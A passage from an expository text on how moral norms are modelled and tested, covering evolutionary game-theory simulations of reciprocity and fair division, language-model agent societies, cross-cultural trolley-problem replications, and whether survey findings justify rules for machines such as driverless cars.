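If w is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5/1, so reciprocators must make up more than half the population. If w is 0.9, it is 0.1/1.8, so they must make up more than one in eighteen. Longer relationships help reciprocators because two of them earn 20 each over ten rounds but only 4 each over two rounds, while a defector can never take more than 3 from a reciprocator.

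Below the threshold, reciprocators die out. The model therefore explains how reciprocity spreads once it is fairly common, but not how one in eighteen individuals came to practise it in the first place. Reciprocators could get started more easily if they lived close together and mostly met each other.

Mistakes reduce what strict reciprocators gain. Suppose they forget to help one time in twenty. If Ana forgets in a round when Ben helps, Ben refuses in the next round while Ana helps, and they keep alternating. Each now averages 1 per round instead of 2. If one of them forgets again while they are alternating, both will refuse from then on, because each helps only if the other helped in the previous round.

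The chance that a reciprocator helps another falls by 5 per cent with each round. This has the same effect on the threshold as a shorter relationship, so w in the formula becomes 0.95 × w. If w is 0.9, it falls to 0.855, and the threshold rises from one in eighteen to about one in twelve. Two reciprocators who meet earn about 13 each instead of 20.

A more forgiving reciprocator helps a third of the time after a refusal. Two of these agents earn almost 18 each, despite the same rate of mistakes. But they also keep helping defectors a third of the time, and can spread only once they make up about 38 per cent of the population. Forgiveness is therefore a good strategy in a society that already cooperates but a poor one among defectors.

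### Dividing a cake

In his 1996 book *Evolution of the Social Contract*, Skyrms asked why people share equally when nobody has a special claim. In the game he analysed, two agents each demand part of a cake without consulting the other. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for; otherwise, neither gets anything. In laboratory versions, people nearly always ask for half. Self-interest alone doesn't explain this, since demanding 90 per cent makes sense if the other person is going to demand 10.

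The simplest version has modest agents, who demand a third, fair agents, who demand half, and greedy agents, who demand two thirds. Suppose the population starts with equal numbers of each:

- Modest agents always get their third.
- Fair agents get half unless they meet a greedy agent, so they average 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.
- Greedy agents are paid only when they meet a modest agent, so they average 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9.

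Under the replicator dynamics, the greedy share falls from a third to a quarter. Fair agents then earn the most and eventually take over. But if the population starts with 50 per cent modest, 40 per cent greedy and 10 per cent fair agents, the fair ones average 0.30 of a cake while the others average 0.33. The fair agents die out, and the population settles at half modest and half greedy. Both types then average a third of a cake, when everyone could have had half.

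To see how often each outcome occurs, Alexander and Skyrms simulated the division of ten dimes from 100,000 random starting mixes.

| Final demands | Number of starting mixes |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4, others 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3, others 7 | 8,801 |
| Some demand 2, others 8 | 1,483 |
| Some demand 1, others 9 | 38 |

About 62 per cent of the starting mixes led to equal division, as did 57 to 63 per cent in versions with larger or smaller coins. Nobody knows whether early societies started from a random mix, so these percentages don't give the probability that a real society would become fair.

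If agents occasionally try a new strategy, a population will eventually escape from an unequal outcome and spend most of its time at equal division. But the escape could take an extremely long time. In a population of 10,000 that has settled on demands of 4 and 6, escaping would require 1,334 of those who demand 6 to try demanding 5 at the same time.

### Whether like meets like

Skyrms got a stronger result in his book by assuming that agents are somewhat more likely than chance to meet others with the same strategy. If p is a strategy's share of the population, an agent using it meets another such agent with probability p + e(1 − p). Skyrms set e at 0.2 and found that every starting mix of the three strategies led to equal division.

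Adding a few fair agents to a population that has settled into a mix of modest and greedy ones shows why. With e at 0.2, this population is 62.5 per cent modest and 37.5 per cent greedy. A fair newcomer meets another fair agent 20 per cent of the time, a modest one 50 per cent and a greedy one 30 per cent. It averages 1/2 × 0.7 = 0.35, slightly more than the 0.33 that everyone else gets, so fairness spreads.

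D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, objected that greedy agents have no reason to meet each other, since they get nothing from it. They kept the 0.2 bias towards meeting one's own kind for fair agents and removed it for the others, and the unequal outcome returned. Without the extra meetings between greedy agents, the population settles at half modest and half greedy. A fair newcomer still meets its own kind 20 per cent of the time, but now meets greedy agents 40 per cent of the time. Its average payoff is 0.30, so fairness dies out again.

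D'Arms and colleagues next let greedy agents avoid each other, just as fair agents sought each other out. The set of starting mixes that led to the unequal outcome grew by about 67 per cent. When they also lowered the payoffs of agents that were choosy about partners, it grew by another 13 per cent. They concluded that who meets whom matters a great deal, although Skyrms had claimed that the details of the process were unimportant.

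Skyrms replied in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models* by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. An outcome that persists once a population is near it supports only a "how possible" explanation. If every starting mix leads to that outcome, and the model is right, the result comes close to a "why necessarily" explanation. He noted that he had called his own result only "perhaps, the beginning of an explanation" of the concept of justice. He also argued that the model with correlated meetings behaves the same way after any sufficiently small change. But D'Arms and colleagues had made a large change, so this argument does not remove their objection.

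Alexander and Skyrms had a better answer, in which similar agents tend to meet without anyone having to assume it. They placed 10,000 agents on a square grid and had each play with its eight nearest neighbours. Each agent then copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better. Equal division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of runs, after about 16 generations on average. The runs in which it didn't take over all began with fewer than 17 fair agents.

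Fairness spreads on the grid from the edges of groups of fair agents. Suppose a fair group borders agents who demand 4 dimes (modest) or 6 (greedy). A greedy agent at the edge gets nothing from its three fair neighbours and at most 30 dimes from the other five, if all of them are modest. The fair agent facing it then earns 35, so the greedy agent copies it and the fair group grows.

When Alexander and Skyrms gave the agents random partners in each generation instead of fixed neighbours, equal division won in only 68 to 70 per cent of runs. This shows that keeping the same neighbours made equal division more likely to win. But greedy agents on the grid cannot move away or choose their partners, which D'Arms and colleagues allowed them to do. The grid is therefore a good answer only if early humans mostly bargained with fixed neighbours. Alexander and Skyrms think this may be closer to the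 truth than bargaining between strangers.

### Learning agents with moral rewards

Agents can also change their behaviour by learning from their own experience. In 2023, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi published *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an early systematic study of this approach. They gave learning agents rewards based on different moral theories and had pairs of them play repeated dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma.

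The helping game shows how such rewards work. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. A selfish learner receives only its own payoff. A utilitarian learner could receive the sum of both agents' payoffs. Helping always raises that sum by 2, so this learner will learn to help everyone, including partners who never help in return. A rule-following learner could receive its own payoff minus a penalty of 2 whenever it refuses someone who helped it in the previous round. Refusing that partner avoids a loss of 1 but incurs the penalty of 2. If the learner considers only the current round, it will learn to help those who helped it and refuse everyone else, much as a reciprocator does.

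The utilitarian learner is kind because the researcher built kindness into its reward, so its behaviour doesn't count as a discovery. Mixing different learners gives more informative results. A selfish learner paired with the utilitarian one can earn 3 per round by always refusing to help, while its partner loses 1. Together they earn 2 per round, compared with 4 if both helped.

The utilitarian reward also requires an agent to know what its partner gained, which people often don't know. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies cooperation between learning agents that cannot observe each other's rewards.

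### A hunter-gatherer society of language models

Strategies such as tit-for-tat leave out most of what people do when they decide whom to trust. Some researchers therefore use language models as agents that can talk, remember past encounters and form opinions of each other. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a text-based hunter-gatherer society with GPT-5-mini controlling each agent. The agents could gather plants, hunt together, share food, talk, steal, fight and have children.

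Each run began with eight agents, two of each moral type. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, and kin-focused agents also cared about their relatives. Reciprocal agents cared about anyone who showed similar concern for others, and universal agents cared about everyone. Each agent received a written description of its type, and its children always inherited that type. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps.

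| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs and selfish ones in four. Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation is the main reason for survival. They also argue that universal agents have an advantage when others are hard to judge, because these agents don't need to work out whom to trust. The runs with hidden types fit this idea, but the runs with less time to talk do not, since reciprocal agents survived in three of them and universal agents in only two. Each setting had four runs, so one different result could change the order.

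Zhou and colleagues repeated the first setting with two other language models, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, and kin-focused agents again survived most often. This makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of GPT-5-mini. They note that their findings broadly agree with earlier theories of cooperation. But the training data for all three models probably included those theories, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from agents trained without them.

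### Comparing artificial societies with people

Bin Tareaf (2026) compared language-model agents with people in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. He ran 12 small, freely downloadable models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, through games with published human results.

In experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, people typically cooperate in 20 to 50 per cent of rounds. Ten of the twelve models cooperated in at least 73 per cent of rounds, and the other two in at most 7 per cent.

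In another game, four agents each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to contribute to a common pool. Every point contributed returns 0.4 points to each of the four, so the group gains but the contributor loses. People usually contribute about half their points at first and about 15 per cent after ten rounds. Eight of the 11 models with enough data also began close to half, but none ended close to the human level. Seven contributed more at the end than at the beginning. In a simple program whose agents contribute when others do, contributions fell from 48 to 7 per cent, which is much closer to how people behave than the results from nearly all the language models.

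Bin Tareaf then let agents punish others by spending their own points to take points away from them. This option raised contributions in a well-known human experiment, but lowered them in four of the nine models he could compare. A researcher using these simulated societies to predict the effect of punishment could have got even its direction wrong.

Trivial changes sometimes mattered as much as the rules of the game. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the two actions were listed, cooperation by Qwen3-14B fell by 58 percentage points. When he changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always the better choice, Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. In the ordinary game, people often defect at the end because their partner can no longer retaliate. Here defecting gained the model nothing, so it was probably repeating a pattern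 from its training data.

The most reliable finding was that agents could agree on a shared name for something, as they did with ten of the 12 models. At first, several models agreed immediately, apparently without negotiating, but every agent had seen the same ten names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, most of the models he retested still agreed, but took longer. The agreement was therefore real, but the identical order had made it faster.

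Larger models might do better, and most of the human results came from Western university students. But larger models also disagree with each other. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested commercial models and found that they differ in how much they cooperate. A result from a society simulated with one model therefore needs checking with other models before anyone treats it as a fact about language models, let alone people.

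Language models could also influence human norms by giving advice about whom to trust. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge people who had helped or refused others, then put these judgements into an evolutionary simulation. The models all judged it good to help someone with a good reputation, but their judgements differed on how to treat someone with a bad one. These differences greatly affected how much cooperation survived. For example, if refusing to help a known cheat damages a person's own reputation, people have less reason to withhold help from cheats. The study forecasts what might happen if people relied on these judgements, rather than explaining where existing norms came from.

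### Could have arisen, did arise, ought to be followed

Simulations are best at showing that a norm could have arisen in a certain way. The agents on Alexander and Skyrms's grid have no sense of justice, yet they end up sharing equally. This refutes the claim that equal sharing could spread only among people who already value fairness. The conclusion is limited, but it holds as long as the program works as intended.

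Researchers need evidence about the past to show that a norm actually arose this way. Binmore (2006) makes this stronger claim about fairness, arguing that fairness norms evolved among prehuman ancestors because they helped groups settle on one of the many possible ways of cooperating. He wants the theory to rest on data from anthropologists as well as on game theory. The evidence would have to show that those ancestors often faced situations like the ones in the models, and that other explanations, such as powerful people imposing the norm, fit the record less well. D'Arms and colleagues suggest looking at how social carnivores divide their prey. They say that lions usually divide it unequally, but admit that they know this from watching nature documentaries.

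It is also unclear what exactly the simulations explain. An agent that always demands half does not think it wrong to demand more, or blame agents that do. DeScioli and Kurzban (2009), in *Mysteries of morality*, criticise evolutionary theories for concentrating on altruism and conscience and neglecting why people condemn others. Volkov, in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, accepts that researchers need to specify what they mean by morality, and suggests modelling moral emotions in terms of what they do, much as Pereira and colleagues did with guilt.

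Neither conclusion shows that a norm is justified. If success in a simulation were enough, greed would be justified in the 38 per cent of starting mixes that led to unequal division. Alexander and Skyrms separately argue for the equal split on the grounds that two people in identical positions should receive identical shares, and only an equal split does this without waste. That argument doesn't depend on how often equal division wins in the simulation.

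Zhou and colleagues suggest that their findings support the view that morality benefits humans. But even if their simulated society were realistic, an agent's survival would not show that its morals were right. Kin-focused agents survived most often when food was plentiful, for example, but few people would conclude that the rich should care only about their families.

### A checklist for judging a simulation

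1. **Vary the assumptions.** Change who meets whom, how strategies spread and how often agents make mistakes, as well as the starting mix. With language-model agents, also change the model, the wording and the order of the options. If the result depends on one assumption, look for independent evidence that the assumption is true of people.

2. **Compare the simulation with human data.** Check how behaviour develops over time and how it responds to a change such as punishment, because a correct starting point or average can hide large errors in both. Run a simple program on the same task too. If it matches people better than a society of language models does, the extra complexity has not helped.

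3. **Predict something that was not built in.** People's tendency to split equally is what Skyrms set out to explain, so reproducing it is a weak test. The grid also implies that fair division should spread faster among fixed neighbours than among changing partners. Researchers could test this by teaching groups of volunteers to divide money unevenly, adding a few people who insist on half, and giving some groups fixed partners and others new ones each round. If fairness spread equally fast in both, the explanation based on neighbours would be in trouble.

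## Testing whether a principle holds beyond the original study

There are six ways to test whether a principle generalises, listed here roughly from the easiest to pass to the hardest:

1. Repeat the same study with new participants.
2. Try new cases.
3. Change something that should not matter, such as the order of the cases.
4. Ask the same people again later.
5. Ask people in other cultures.
6. Give people a real choice instead of an imagined one.

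The order is only approximate. A rule about how to greet an elder might govern everyday behaviour in one country and be unknown in another. Researchers have also rarely run all six tests on the same principle.

### The same study repeated

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported in 2008 that moral reminders reduce cheating. Students who first recalled the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer number puzzles than students who first recalled ten books from school, when both groups could exaggerate their scores for money. Twenty-five laboratories later repeated the experiment with a shared protocol, and *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of 19 of them, with 4,674 participants. People who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 *more* puzzles than the others, a difference small enough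 to be chance. The original effect may also have been chance, or it may have depended on something about those students that the later laboratories did not reproduce, so it is not a sound basis for a general principle.

Another well-known finding has been replicated. In 2009, Joshua Greene and colleagues reported that Americans judge a sacrifice more harshly if the agent uses personal force, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge instead of using a switch to open a trapdoor under him. For *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated the experiments in 45 countries. In the Western countries, personal force lowered the average acceptability rating by 0.59 points on a nine-point scale. The study also confirmed the 2009 finding that force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others than when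 it is a side effect. In the Western countries, force lowered acceptability by 1.23 points more when the death was a means.

A successful repeat shows that the pattern is real, but not what produces it. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) argues that labelling a sacrifice "utilitarian" and a refusal "deontological" assumes that people reason in only these two ways, that each way always leads to the same answer, and that nobody makes mistakes. If half the participants sacrifice the one person and half refuse, there may be two kinds of moral reasoner, or everyone may be guessing, and a repeat of the study would find the same split in either case.

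### New cases

Bago and colleagues also gave each participant a dilemma with the same structure as the trolley problem but a different story, about a speedboat and people drowning in the sea. In the West, force lowered acceptability by 0.51 points, nearly as much as in the trolley version. The extra effect of force when the death was a means of saving others fell by about half, from 1.23 points to 0.64. The simple principle that force makes an action less acceptable therefore generalised better than the more complicated principle that force matters more when the death is a means.

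Some effects even reverse when the setting changes. Earlier trolley studies had found that people judge the same sacrifice differently depending on the role of the person who makes it. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) moved the problem to a more familiar setting in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, and the effect on judgements of what the person ought to do reversed. Results like this are especially worrying in moral psychology because so many studies use the same few dilemmas. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* describes the usual dilemmas as a small and highly similar set, and offers alternatives based on historic events, which participants took more seriously.

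A principle can also hold for new cases too easily. In *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025) taught people rules that belong to no known moral tradition. Participants had to choose which of two groups of hostages to save. The groups were always the same size, and each was shown as a die with small figures of people inside its dots. One die had fewer dots, with more people in each. After every choice, the program told participants whether they were "correct". For some participants, the correct group was the one with fewer dots, and for others the one with more.

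Participants trained to save the group with fewer dots did so in 94 per cent of the 30 training trials. They then did so in 97 per cent of 20 new trials, although the program no longer gave feedback. By this measure, they had a moral principle that generalised to new cases.

In a second experiment, with 240 people, one of the groups in the new trials was larger than the other. Many participants, but not all, broke their rule to save more lives. When the larger group had fewer dots, people trained to choose more dots saved it 66 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for people who had received no feedback. Trained participants who had followed the rule more consistently in training tended to save the larger group less often (r = −0.63).

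Kusev and colleagues take their results as evidence that people learn and revise moral rules "on the fly". But participants may have treated the task as a puzzle with answers set by the experimenter, and the researchers did not ask whether they thought it morally wrong to save the group with fewer dots. In the first experiment, the new trials gave participants no reason to abandon the rule. A useful new case must differ from the old ones in a way that could make the principle fail, as the larger groups did.

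### A different order

The order in which people read two moral dilemmas changes how they judge them, even though order is morally irrelevant, and philosophical training does not seem to reduce this effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared more than 300 philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. Participants judged pairs of cases in different orders, including diverting a trolley onto a side track and pushing a man off a footbridge. People who read the footbridge case first were more likely to give the two cases the same rating. Order effects were about as large among philosophers as in the other groups.

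The order of the cases also influenced whether the philosophers later said they accepted general principles, such as the principle of double effect. This complicates finding principles by consulting experts, because the philosophers may have adjusted their principles to fit verdicts they would not have given if the cases had come in another order.

In a follow-up study in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether more thought would reduce the effects of order. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of each case before answering, but this made no difference. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these issues.

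Most people still judge the two cases differently whichever one they see first, so the distinction is not an artefact of the order. But the exact size of the difference does change with the order. Researchers can keep this from biasing an average by randomising the order, but each person's answers will still depend partly on which case they saw first.

### The same people on another day

In most studies, researchers ask each question once and treat the answer as the person's view. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people's answers stay the same over time. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants saw 60 pairs of patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive a kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and of the facts about them to make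 the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. Three of the six repeated pairs were easy, and nearly everyone favoured the same patient. In one, the favoured patient would gain 20 years of life instead of 5, had two elderly dependents instead of none, and had waited longer. The other three pairs divided people. For each pair, Boerstler and colleagues calculated how often each person gave their own most common answer, a figure that cannot fall below 50 per cent. The average was over 99 per cent for the easy pairs and 86 to 88 per cent for the controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people answered all six pairs the same way every time.

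Even at 86 per cent consistency, a person will give different answers on two randomly chosen days about 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Boerstler and colleagues cite similar results from an earlier study of trolley-style dilemmas, in which 8 to 20 per cent of participants changed their minds about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

People seem to change their answers mainly when a decision is close, and carelessness does not seem to be the cause. For one controversial pair of patients, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They also changed their answers more often when an equation fitted to their other choices gave the two patients similar scores.

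Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session, to see whether people's overall way of deciding had changed. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 to 83 per cent of the 5.76 million possible pairs of patients, depending on the type of model. This was only slightly more often than models of two different people, which agreed on 73 to 78 per cent. When the researchers ran the same analysis on artificial participants who always followed one fixed rule, two models of the same participant agreed only 89 per cent of the time. Sixty choices are evidently too few to determine a rule precisely, which could account for more than half of the apparent change in real people.

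A population's average response can stay stable even when individuals change their answers. If ten people switch from patient A to patient B and ten others switch from B to A, the average stays the same. A principle such as "people give weight to years of life gained" could therefore hold every day, even if a prediction about what one person will choose tomorrow fails. Instability matters much more to anyone who wants to build a machine that follows one person's values after a single survey. A model that always predicted each person's usual answer to every controversial pair would still get about one answer in eight wrong.

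### One order of dilemmas, 42 countries

In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) used the Moral Machine website to ask 70,000 people, in ten languages, about three trolley problems. Two were the side track and the footbridge. In the third, the side track loops back towards the five people, and a bystander can divert the trolley onto the loop, where one person's body will stop it before it reaches them. The death on the loop seems to be a means of saving the five, as it is on the footbridge, but nobody has to push anyone.

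On average across countries, 81 per cent of people chose to sacrifice one person on the side track, 72 per cent on the loop and 51 per cent on the footbridge. This order held in all 42 countries. An earlier project, Many Labs 2, had found the same order less clearly. The side track was significantly more acceptable than the loop in only 11 of its 19 countries. Most of the others showed a difference in the same direction, but had small samples.

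The percentages themselves varied widely. People in the United States were much more willing to sacrifice someone than people in China or Japan. Willingness was higher in countries with more relational mobility, the ease with which people can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across the 23 countries with data on relational mobility, the correlation was between 0.56 and 0.67, depending on the dilemma. Awad and colleagues suggest that approving of a sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy, which is a bigger problem where friends are hard to replace. A correlation between countries cannot establish this explanation, and Asian countries accounted for most of the correlation.

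A principle can therefore be universal in direction without being universal in strength. Suppose the probability that a person accepts a sacrifice is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × F))

F is 1 if the sacrifice requires pushing someone and 0 otherwise. The number a measures general willingness to sacrifice one person for several, and b is the weight against pushing. In an invented example, a is 2 and b is 1 in one country, while a is 0.5 and b is 1.5 in another.

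| | Accept diverting the trolley | Accept pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 (a = 2, b = 1) | 88% | 73% |
| Country 2 (a = 0.5, b = 1.5) | 62% | 27% |

The principle "pushing makes a sacrifice worse" holds in both countries, since b is positive in both. But "pushing is unacceptable" describes the view of most people in the second country and few in the first. A study would have to report both the order of the dilemmas and the majority verdict on pushing to show what the countries have in common and where they disagree.

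### How far the effect of force extends

Bago and colleagues' data from 45 countries show the same pattern in more detail. They grouped the countries into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters, the same names used for the Moral Machine's clusters. The table shows by how many points personal force lowered acceptability, and how much larger this drop was when the death was a means of saving others.

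| Cluster | Force, trolley | Force, speedboat | Extra drop if a means, trolley | Extra drop if a means, speedboat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 0.59 | 0.51 | 1.23 | 0.64 |
| Southern | 1.10 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.11 |
| Eastern | 0.85 | 1.18 | −0.11 | 0.03 |

Force made a sacrifice less acceptable in all three clusters and both stories, but the effect was largest in the Southern cluster for the trolley story and in the Eastern cluster for the speedboat story. The trolley results alone therefore don't show that people in Southern countries care most about force.

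Only the Western cluster clearly showed an extra effect of force when the death is a means. The effect may be specific to the West, but the evidence is too weak to tell. Bago and colleagues had calculated that they needed 1,800 people per cluster, but after exclusions they had 690 in the Southern cluster and 323 in the Eastern one for the trolley version. They had excluded 81 per cent of the 27,502 participants, most often because the participants already knew about such dilemmas. When they included everyone, the Eastern cluster also showed the effect for the trolley version, but still not for the speedboat version.

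Neither project supports a claim about all of humanity. Of the visitors to the trolley pages who gave their details, 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were under 32 and 73 per cent had been to college. Bago and colleagues also studied mostly young, educated internet users, and they note that they did not reach hunter-gatherer societies.

Small communities may differ from these samples and from each other. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that Indigenous participants from the remote Yalimo valley in Papua had a weaker preference for utilitarian answers than Canadians did. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such answers among a farming population in Nicaragua. Awad and colleagues note that in some small-scale societies, whether a harm was accidental or intended makes little or no difference to people's judgements. If so, the principle that intent matters fails this test, though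 many psychologists would have expected to find it everywhere.

Awad and colleagues think basic cognitive processes explain the shared order of the three dilemmas better than cultural norms do. This would fit Mikhail's proposal that people share a moral grammar. However, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* points out that Awad and colleagues give no evidence for this explanation. Young, educated people with internet access have a lot of culture in common, including laws against killing and many of the same films. A universal finding can have a cultural cause if the relevant part of the culture is very widespread.

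### Why abstract principles travel further

The most general principles have the widest support. The theory of morality-as-cooperation holds that morality is a collection of solutions to problems that arise whenever people live together. It predicts that people everywhere will consider seven kinds of behaviour good: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting other people's property.

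In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the prediction on anthropologists' written accounts of 60 societies. They looked for passages that described one of the seven behaviours and recorded whether people thought it good or bad. People thought it good in 961 of 962 cases. The exception was among the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others.

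Reading such records by hand is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to search the records of 256 societies for words associated with each of the seven. They again found most of the seven in most societies and in every region, with minor variations by region and by how people obtained their food. Their results also agreed with the earlier hand-coding, though a word search is less precise than a human reader because a passage can mention sharing without anyone approving of it.

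Language models can use more of the context, but they do not always agree with people. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from models and experts on 2,436 ethnographic passages. One passage said that adultery was rare among the "Laplanders", who kept the marriage tie sacred. The model counted this as a family value, but the human coder did not.

Both surveys of societies also depend on what anthropologists chose to record and on seven categories set in advance, so they could confirm that these seven are widespread but could not discover others. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory neglects purity and disgust, which matter in many moral codes. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* tries to avoid the problem by using AI to sort traditional societies' own lists of acts that bring divine punishment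 into categories.

Part of the reason why such principles hold so widely is logical. Compare two rules:

- An eldest son must take his elderly parents into his home.
- People must help their parents.

Anyone who accepts the first rule is committed to the second, so the second must hold in at least as many societies. But it settles fewer cases. An eldest son who pays for a nurse and lives in another city breaks the first rule, but the second doesn't settle whether he has done enough. Each time researchers remove a detail from a principle, more societies can agree with it, but each society has more left to decide for itself.

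Abstract principles also give little guidance when they conflict. The societies in the sample might all approve of both loyalty to relatives and fair division, but disagree about whether an official may give a job to a cousin. The Chuuk exception is arguably a conflict between bravery and respect for property. Curry and colleagues tested whether people value each kind of cooperation, which does not require ranking them. A modeller who wants to predict verdicts on hard cases needs to know how much weight people give each principle, and these weights are what vary most between countries in the trolley studies.

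### Mice, people and real electric shocks

All of these tests use what people say. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave 192 students in Belgium a choice that seemed real. Each student saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

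Thirty-four per cent of the students who only imagined the choice left the five mice to be shocked, compared with 16 per cent of those in the laboratory. This counts against the idea that real victims make people more reluctant to cause harm. Bostyn and colleagues speculate that some people might give the more principled-sounding answer on paper to make a good impression.

They also tested whether hypothetical answers predict what individuals do. Every student had rated, on a five-point scale, how appropriate it was to sacrifice someone in ten trolley-style dilemmas. With each extra point, the odds of choosing to shock the single mouse were 2.14 times as high in the imagined version and 1.35 times as high in the laboratory. The laboratory result was not statistically significant.

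This result does not clearly show that trolley problems fail to predict behaviour, although many people have taken it that way. From the published figures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the laboratory result runs from about 0.7 to 2.7. That range includes both 1, which would mean no relationship, and 2.14, the figure for the imagined version. The students said afterwards that they had been, on average, 55 per cent certain that there would be no shocks, although most had felt very uncomfortable. Students whose ratings showed more approval of sacrifice also felt less doubt and discomfort about the real decision.

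A larger experiment with human victims did find a connection between hypothetical and real choices. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports on 794 people who had to decide whether two volunteers would receive a real, painful shock or a third would receive it instead. According to the paper's summary, their answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted their choices moderately well. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in his Psyche essay, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Neither how close the participants were to the volunteers nor the volunteers' gender made a significant difference.

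The participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched. Many explained that they wanted to spread the pain fairly, since some volunteers had already suffered and others had not. Bostyn adds that a person's first choice did not predict the second. This is compatible with a third of them switching, because if four in five people shocked the single volunteer each time, regardless of their first choice, 32 per cent would switch.

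An equation that counts only the people harmed in the current round cannot predict this behaviour, even if it fits hypothetical answers well. It also needs a term for who was harmed in the previous round. Other participants mentioned considerations that a typical vignette also leaves out. One thought the pair would suffer less because they had each other, and another did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim.

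Real choices can also bring in self-interest. Bostyn and colleagues cite *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012), which found that people were more willing to harm others for money in a real situation than in a hypothetical one. A person who takes the money may still think it wrong, and if so, the principle correctly describes their judgement but not their behaviour. By contrast, a volunteer who switches for the sake of fairness is acting on a moral consideration that the original principle omitted.

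### Four principles and six tests

The table compares four descriptive principles with the evidence from these studies.

| Test | It is better to save the greater number | Personal force makes a sacrifice worse | Save the group with more dots | Cooperation is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same study repeated | Held: about four in five people accept diverting the trolley | Held in Western countries | Held: new participants learned it again | Held with a different method, in 256 societies |
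| New cases | Mostly held: untrained people usually saved the larger group of hostages | Held for the speedboat | Held for equal groups, often failed for unequal ones | Not tested |
| Different order | Partly failed: verdicts depend on which case comes first | Partly failed: the gap between the cases changes in size | Not tested | Not tested |
| Same people later | Partly failed: 8 to 20 per cent changed their answers | Not tested separately | Not tested | Not tested |
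| Other cultures | Widely accepted for the side track, but at different levels | Held in direction, varied in strength | Not tested | Held in nearly every recorded case, in 60 societies |
| Real choices | Partly held: 84 per cent spared the five mice, but many people switched when choosing a second time between human volunteers | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

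## Deciding which findings may be programmed into a machine

A finding can be consistent across many tests and still make a bad rule for a machine. When Agrawal and colleagues tested their Moral Machine equation on new participants, people saved criminals less often than they saved other humans in all 18 planned comparisons. Few results in moral psychology are so consistent, but consistency alone would not justify a carmaker programming its cars to hit a convicted thief before anyone else.

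### From "is" to "ought"

The carmaker might argue as follows:

1. People protect criminals less than other humans.
2. Therefore, a driverless car should protect criminals less than other humans.

The premise describes what people do in a study, while the conclusion is about what a car should do. People could be consistently wrong, so the premise could be true and the conclusion false. To derive the conclusion, the carmaker also needs a bridging premise, a normative principle that connects what people do to what the car should do.

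One candidate premise is "A car should do whatever most survey respondents choose". This makes the argument valid, but it can imply contradictory instructions. In Bigman and Gray's surveys, most people who had to choose between men and women wanted the car to save women, while nearly everyone who could choose equal treatment did so. The carmaker would need some other basis for deciding which question to rely on.

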